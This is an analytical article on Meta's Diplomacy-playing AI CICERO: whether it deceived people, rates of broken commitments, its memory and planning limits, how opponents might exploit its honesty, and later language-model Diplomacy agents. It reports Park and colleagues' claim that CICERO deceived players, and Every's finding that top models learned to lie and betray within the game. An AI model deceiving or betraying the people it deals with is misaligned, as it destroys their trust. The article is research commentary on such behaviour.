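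When the study appeared in *Patterns* in May 2024, Meta told the *New York Post* that its researchers had trained the models only to play Diplomacy, according to an article reposted by Prophecy Update (2024). This is relevant to whether CICERO was a danger outside the game, but not to whether the *Science* paper had described its honesty accurately. Goff does not appear to have replied to the study publicly. His comments on Reddit and to Motherboard came before it.

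Park and colleagues wrongly write that Meta trained CICERO on a "truthful" subset of the games. Only the model that labelled the messages was restricted to that subset. More importantly, they chose their examples from the thousands of messages CICERO sent, so the examples show that serious deception could happen, but not how often it did or whether people behaved any better.

### How often CICERO broke its word

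The 2024 games against people provide a comparison. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a commitment as broken when a player promised or agreed to a move and then did not order it. They used the same automatic parser they had used to measure persuasion.

| Who made the commitment | Messages sent | Commitments flagged as broken | Rate per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
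| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

Per message, CICERO broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. This is hard to reconcile with Park's description of it, in the interview with Aron, as "a master of deception". But CICERO sent many more messages, and each copy of it broke 1.3 commitments per game, nearly the same as the 1.4 for each person. The best measure would be the share of promises that each side broke, because counting per message makes a player who sends many messages without promises look more reliable.

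The detector was also unreliable. Only 51% of the cases it flagged were real, and it found 71% of all real cases. If its error rates differed between people's messages and CICERO's, the true gap between them could be smaller or larger than it appears.

The researchers also asked people to mark their own lies. Using a broad definition that included hedging about an alliance, players marked 318 messages, or nearly five per person per game, of which 273 went to CICERO and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6%. Dividing each by the messages sent to that kind of opponent gives about 5.3% and 2.0%, a proportionally smaller but still clear difference. The 2.0% rate gives Goff and Miller some support, since experienced players can lie occasionally while lying in only one message in fifty.

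Players nevertheless thought that CICERO lied more often than people did, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. These suspicions are poor evidence of lying, because when people wrote to each other, the recipients suspected 162 messages and were right about only five. Knowing that bots were playing may also have made players more suspicious.

No one labeled CICERO's own lies, so the study cannot directly test Goff's claim that it lied only by accident. That would require comparing each message with CICERO's intent when it sent the message. The researchers had access to these intents but used them to measure persuasion. Their count of broken commitments also covers only specific moves, so it misses false promises of alliance. In one case they describe, a human playing Italy deceptively accepted an alliance with CICERO, which was playing Turkey, and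 the detector could not catch it. The count could also miss CICERO's promises of long-term help, which its planner did the least to back up.

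## Weaknesses, and whether experts would still win

CICERO's promises of long-term help were unreliable because its planner used conversation only to serve the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues make this point in their paper's closing discussion and add that CICERO might have used dialogue more strategically if it had modelled how a message affects a relationship over the whole game. Goff co-wrote that paper but does not seem to have discussed this limit in his own public comments.

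### Planning and memory

CICERO did look ahead on the board. The model that estimated each player's final score had learned from self-play which positions tend to turn out well. But as Brown and colleagues explain, its inputs were only the units, the supply centres and the recent moves, not the conversation. Suppose two games reach the same position by the same moves, but Germany trusts France completely in one and has just caught France in a lie in the other. The model would give France the same expected score in both.

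A human expert would value that trust and might give up a supply centre in 1902 to have a loyal ally in 1906. CICERO could make the same concession if the resulting position looked good or if people usually made it, but not to earn the other player's goodwill.

CICERO's memory was also short. The language model and the model that predicted moves from conversation could each process at most 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That limit covered the board, recent orders and other game information as well as the messages. CICERO sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, so older ones dropped out, and those recording a deal made in 1902 could be gone by 1905. An opponent could then misquote the deal, and CICERO would have no record to check. The planner provided some protection by rejecting moves that would hurt CICERO too much, whatever the other player said about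 an old agreement.

### Contradictions and silences

CICERO could also contradict itself within a short conversation. Brown and colleagues print an example from a test game in which CICERO played Austria and one of the paper's authors played Italy. CICERO asked whether Italy could move its army from Venice to Piedmont and another from Apulia to Venice. Italy said that was the plan. Later CICERO said it was "not a fan of the move to Venice" and asked whether Italy would hold there instead. Italy objected, "You suggested I move to Venice!", but agreed to hold and offered support into the Aegean. CICERO replied that all was well and accepted the support.

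CICERO's plan probably changed between the two messages. The language model then wrote the second message to suit the new plan and, unlike a person, did not acknowledge the old one. Poor memory is an unlikely cause because the exchange is so short.

The team also found that the language model described moves that had never happened, miscounted armies by one or two, mishandled words like "can't" and "won't", and gave poor reasons for complicated plans. Experts labelled 214 of 1,457 messages (15%) from ten league games as nonsense. These games were played before the final version entered. In a separate test, the nonsense filters caught 83% of bad messages. If both rates held for the final version's drafts, and the filters rejected about half of all drafts, about 5% of the messages CICERO sent would have been nonsense, or about seven per game. This is a rough estimate, and other filters probably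 removed some of these messages.

Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that opponents overlooked such mistakes because they were short of time and because people sometimes make similar ones.

CICERO could also fail to send messages when it needed to. A separate model determined whether to message each player, but it had no information about CICERO's plans. The team added rules to make CICERO start more conversations, such as contacting a player whenever it planned to support them. But silence can hurt a player in Diplomacy, because others often take it as a sign of an attack.

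This seems to have happened in a recorded game. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* links to a video of a Diplomacy expert playing against six copies of CICERO. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz analyses what appears to be the same game in *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022). The human played Russia and had agreed with Austria to keep out of Galicia, a region between them. When Austria did not reply one turn, the human feared an attack and moved into Galicia, and the war that followed nearly finished Russia. Mowshowitz calls the silence "a rather painful bug".

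### Can opponents exploit an honest player?

Mowshowitz argues that anyone who knows CICERO does not mislead on purpose can exploit it by checking in with it every turn. An opponent could ask where it plans to attack, get a mostly honest answer and defend accordingly.

Goff addressed this possible weakness in emails to Motherboard, though not in reply to Mowshowitz. He said that CICERO gave away more of its attacks as it became more truthful, and that this "didn't matter". The target first assumes the attacker is lying, then suspects a trick and believes the message, then suspects a double bluff, and so on. Goff said the trust people place in such information is "zero". He also said he often announces his own attacks, because players who see him tell the truth about attacking will believe him when he promises not to attack.

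Whether he is right depends on what the target knows and can do about the attack. Suppose CICERO, playing France, has an army in the Ruhr that could enter either Munich or Kiel. Both are empty, and Germany has one army in Berlin that can block only one of these moves. CICERO announces that it will move to Munich.

- If Germany thinks a stranger is as likely to bluff as to tell the truth, the message is worthless. Germany guesses, and France gets in half the time.
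- If Germany knows that nine in ten of CICERO's announcements are true, it blocks Munich. France now gets in only one time in ten.

Goff's argument is fairly strong for a single game against strangers. The target has little time to learn CICERO's habits, and some attacks have so much support that a warning makes no difference. Because CICERO kept replanning, an honest answer could also be out of date by the end of the turn.

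The argument is much weaker in repeated play. If, as Goff reasons, honest announcements teach other players to believe CICERO's promises, they also teach them to believe its threats, so CICERO can't count on people to ignore its warnings. Within one blitz game, an attentive opponent could begin to notice that its announcements are honest, and someone who had read about CICERO would know from the start.

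Bakhtin and colleagues warn that a player could exploit CICERO if these leaks revealed which territory it meant to attack. Brown and colleagues compare this to announcing "Rock" before a round of rock-paper-scissors. CICERO's filter against harmful messages compared eight drafts at a time. It acted only when the best and worst drafts differed enough in their estimated effect on CICERO's score, which the team expected to happen about 15% of the time. It then removed the three worst drafts and chose at random from the other five.

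The filter estimated the effect of each draft message using a model of how people respond in ordinary games, where they have good reason to doubt an announced attack. It would therefore probably underestimate the harm of revealing a planned attack to a player who knew that CICERO was honest, which is when revealing it would do the most harm.

Mowshowitz thinks players can also exploit CICERO's indifference to revenge. In the recorded game, the copies of CICERO sometimes threatened to hand their supply centres to a third player if attacked, but these threats were mostly empty. Mowshowitz says the human's position improved considerably after spring 1904, when the human began considering what a bot would do, although luck and a well-timed attack by Italy on Austria also helped. In Meta's league, opponents who took CICERO for a person had more reason to fear retaliation.

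A co-author of the *Science* paper, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's Substack, cited evidence that knowing about a bot is not enough to beat it. In January 2022, the team's earlier program, Diplodocus, finished first in a 200-game tournament without talking, even though players knew that each game included a bot. Those players could try to exploit the fact that it did not take revenge, but they could not test its honesty without conversation.

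The games run by Wongkamjan and colleagues did include conversation, and CICERO still won 20 of the 24. But the researchers do not report whether people who had faced CICERO before scored better against it, and they did not ask anyone to try the tactic Mowshowitz describes. They could have tested it by telling half the players that CICERO's answers usually matched its current plan, then comparing how well the two groups defended.

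### Longer turns

On Reddit, the player AnArgumentativeFool asked whether the team would test CICERO with 24 hours per turn, and doubted that machines were close to superhuman play in formats that depend more on communication with the best players. Dinan, replying from the MetaAI_Official account, agreed that long turns would be harder, because people send about as many messages as in blitz, but much longer and probably more complex ones. Players also have more time to question a mistake, which could lead CICERO to make more.

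Bakhtin and colleagues describe how that might happen. A person who notices an error may ask CICERO to explain it, which was among the things it did worst. One incoherent reply also made another more likely, because the language model copied its own style. Longer messages would also fill its 2,048-token context sooner, leaving room for fewer past turns.

Goff also wrote that in games with 24-hour turns, an AI that answered within five minutes at any time of day "would not feel right at all", so the team would have to add what he called "anti-weirdness" steps. He thought turns of 15 to 30 minutes would be the most intense test, because players would send longer and more complex messages while still having to negotiate tactics quickly.

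His suggestion is good because it would make the conversation harder without making games last for months. A game of sixteen rounds, as in the league, would take four to eight hours. CICERO would also lose some of its speed advantage over people holding six conversations at once.

But more time could help CICERO too. Brown and colleagues say it used its planner only for the current turn's intents to save computing time. Longer turns might have let it plan further ahead, but the team would have had to build and test that change, and it would not have lengthened the language model's memory. The closest thing to a test of Goff's idea is Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, where CICERO kept winning with ten-minute turns, but those turns were shorter than the range he proposed.

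### Would champions beat it?

Goff does not appear to have said publicly whether he or other champions would beat CICERO. He compared its even temper to that of strong players, but did not compare their results. When AnArgumentativeFool asked a question that mentioned the best players, Goff addressed only the length of turns. The videos on Meta's launch page, including one in which CICERO suggests a better move to a player called Adam, are only demonstrations. According to a commenter on Mowshowitz's post, the expert in the recorded game does not seem to be Goff.

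Others were more willing to judge. Mowshowitz called CICERO's tactics mediocre and its strategy "lousy". He did not expect it to do well at a world championship with full-length turns, but would not have been shocked if further work had fixed that. The co-author who replied to him had placed third in that year's North American championship, and said that expert players generally considered CICERO's tactics and strategy extremely strong, perhaps at expert level, but saw room for improvement in its dialogue.

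The two also argued over one move. Mowshowitz thought France should have shipped an army to England instead of fighting for Belgium. The co-author consulted an expert, who found both plans reasonable but preferred Belgium because it took a centre from France's main rival. Mowshowitz admitted to having played only one tournament game and added the objections to the post. The co-author is more credible on tactics, despite having a stake in the project. Mowshowitz's doubts about reputation and long negotiations don't depend on that dispute.

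CICERO's place in the top 10% of the league does not show whether experts would still beat it. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* says that about 10% of CICERO's human opponents beat it, whereas the human champion at Go would now lose 100–0. The 10% figure is misleading because it counts people with a higher average score, and many more probably finished ahead of CICERO at least once. A 100–0 record is also not a realistic standard for Diplomacy, where six opponents can combine against any player.

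A fair match against champions would need many games. If scores vary from game to game as much as they did in the team's simulations, detecting a five-point difference in average score between CICERO and one champion at the same table would take about 300 games, or 600 hours at two hours each. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 75 games.

Wongkamjan and colleagues say that CICERO won "including against top players". This is the best evidence that strong players can lose to it, but the paper gives neither their titles nor separate results for them. A strong human in those games also faced several copies of CICERO at once, so the games don't show how one CICERO would do against six champions. It could plausibly compete with them in anonymous blitz, where good tactics matter a lot and opponents have little time to study it. Champions who knew its habits would probably have the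 advantage in long games.

### Later Diplomacy agents

Researchers have since built Diplomacy players from general-purpose language models, but mostly to test them against other programs. *DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model for the game and compared it with CICERO in matches without negotiation, so its results measure only tactics. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) first tested whether language models could play at all without negotiation, then ran games with the seven powers split among two to five models.

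Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, studied a task closer to CICERO's. They built software that describes the board in text so that ordinary language models can play full-press Diplomacy without special training, whereas CICERO had needed a purpose-built planner. Even a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish games, and larger models did best.

Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* describes a related project in which models could send up to five messages per negotiation round, privately or to everyone. It reports that the most successful models learned to lie and betray. This seems to contradict Goff's view that lying is a poor strategy, but the victims were other models. They may be easier to fool than experienced people, as the bots in CICERO's simulations were.

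None of these projects appears to have tested its agents in full-press games against strong human players. A newer model may well negotiate better than CICERO did, but no one seems to have published games against champions that would show it.
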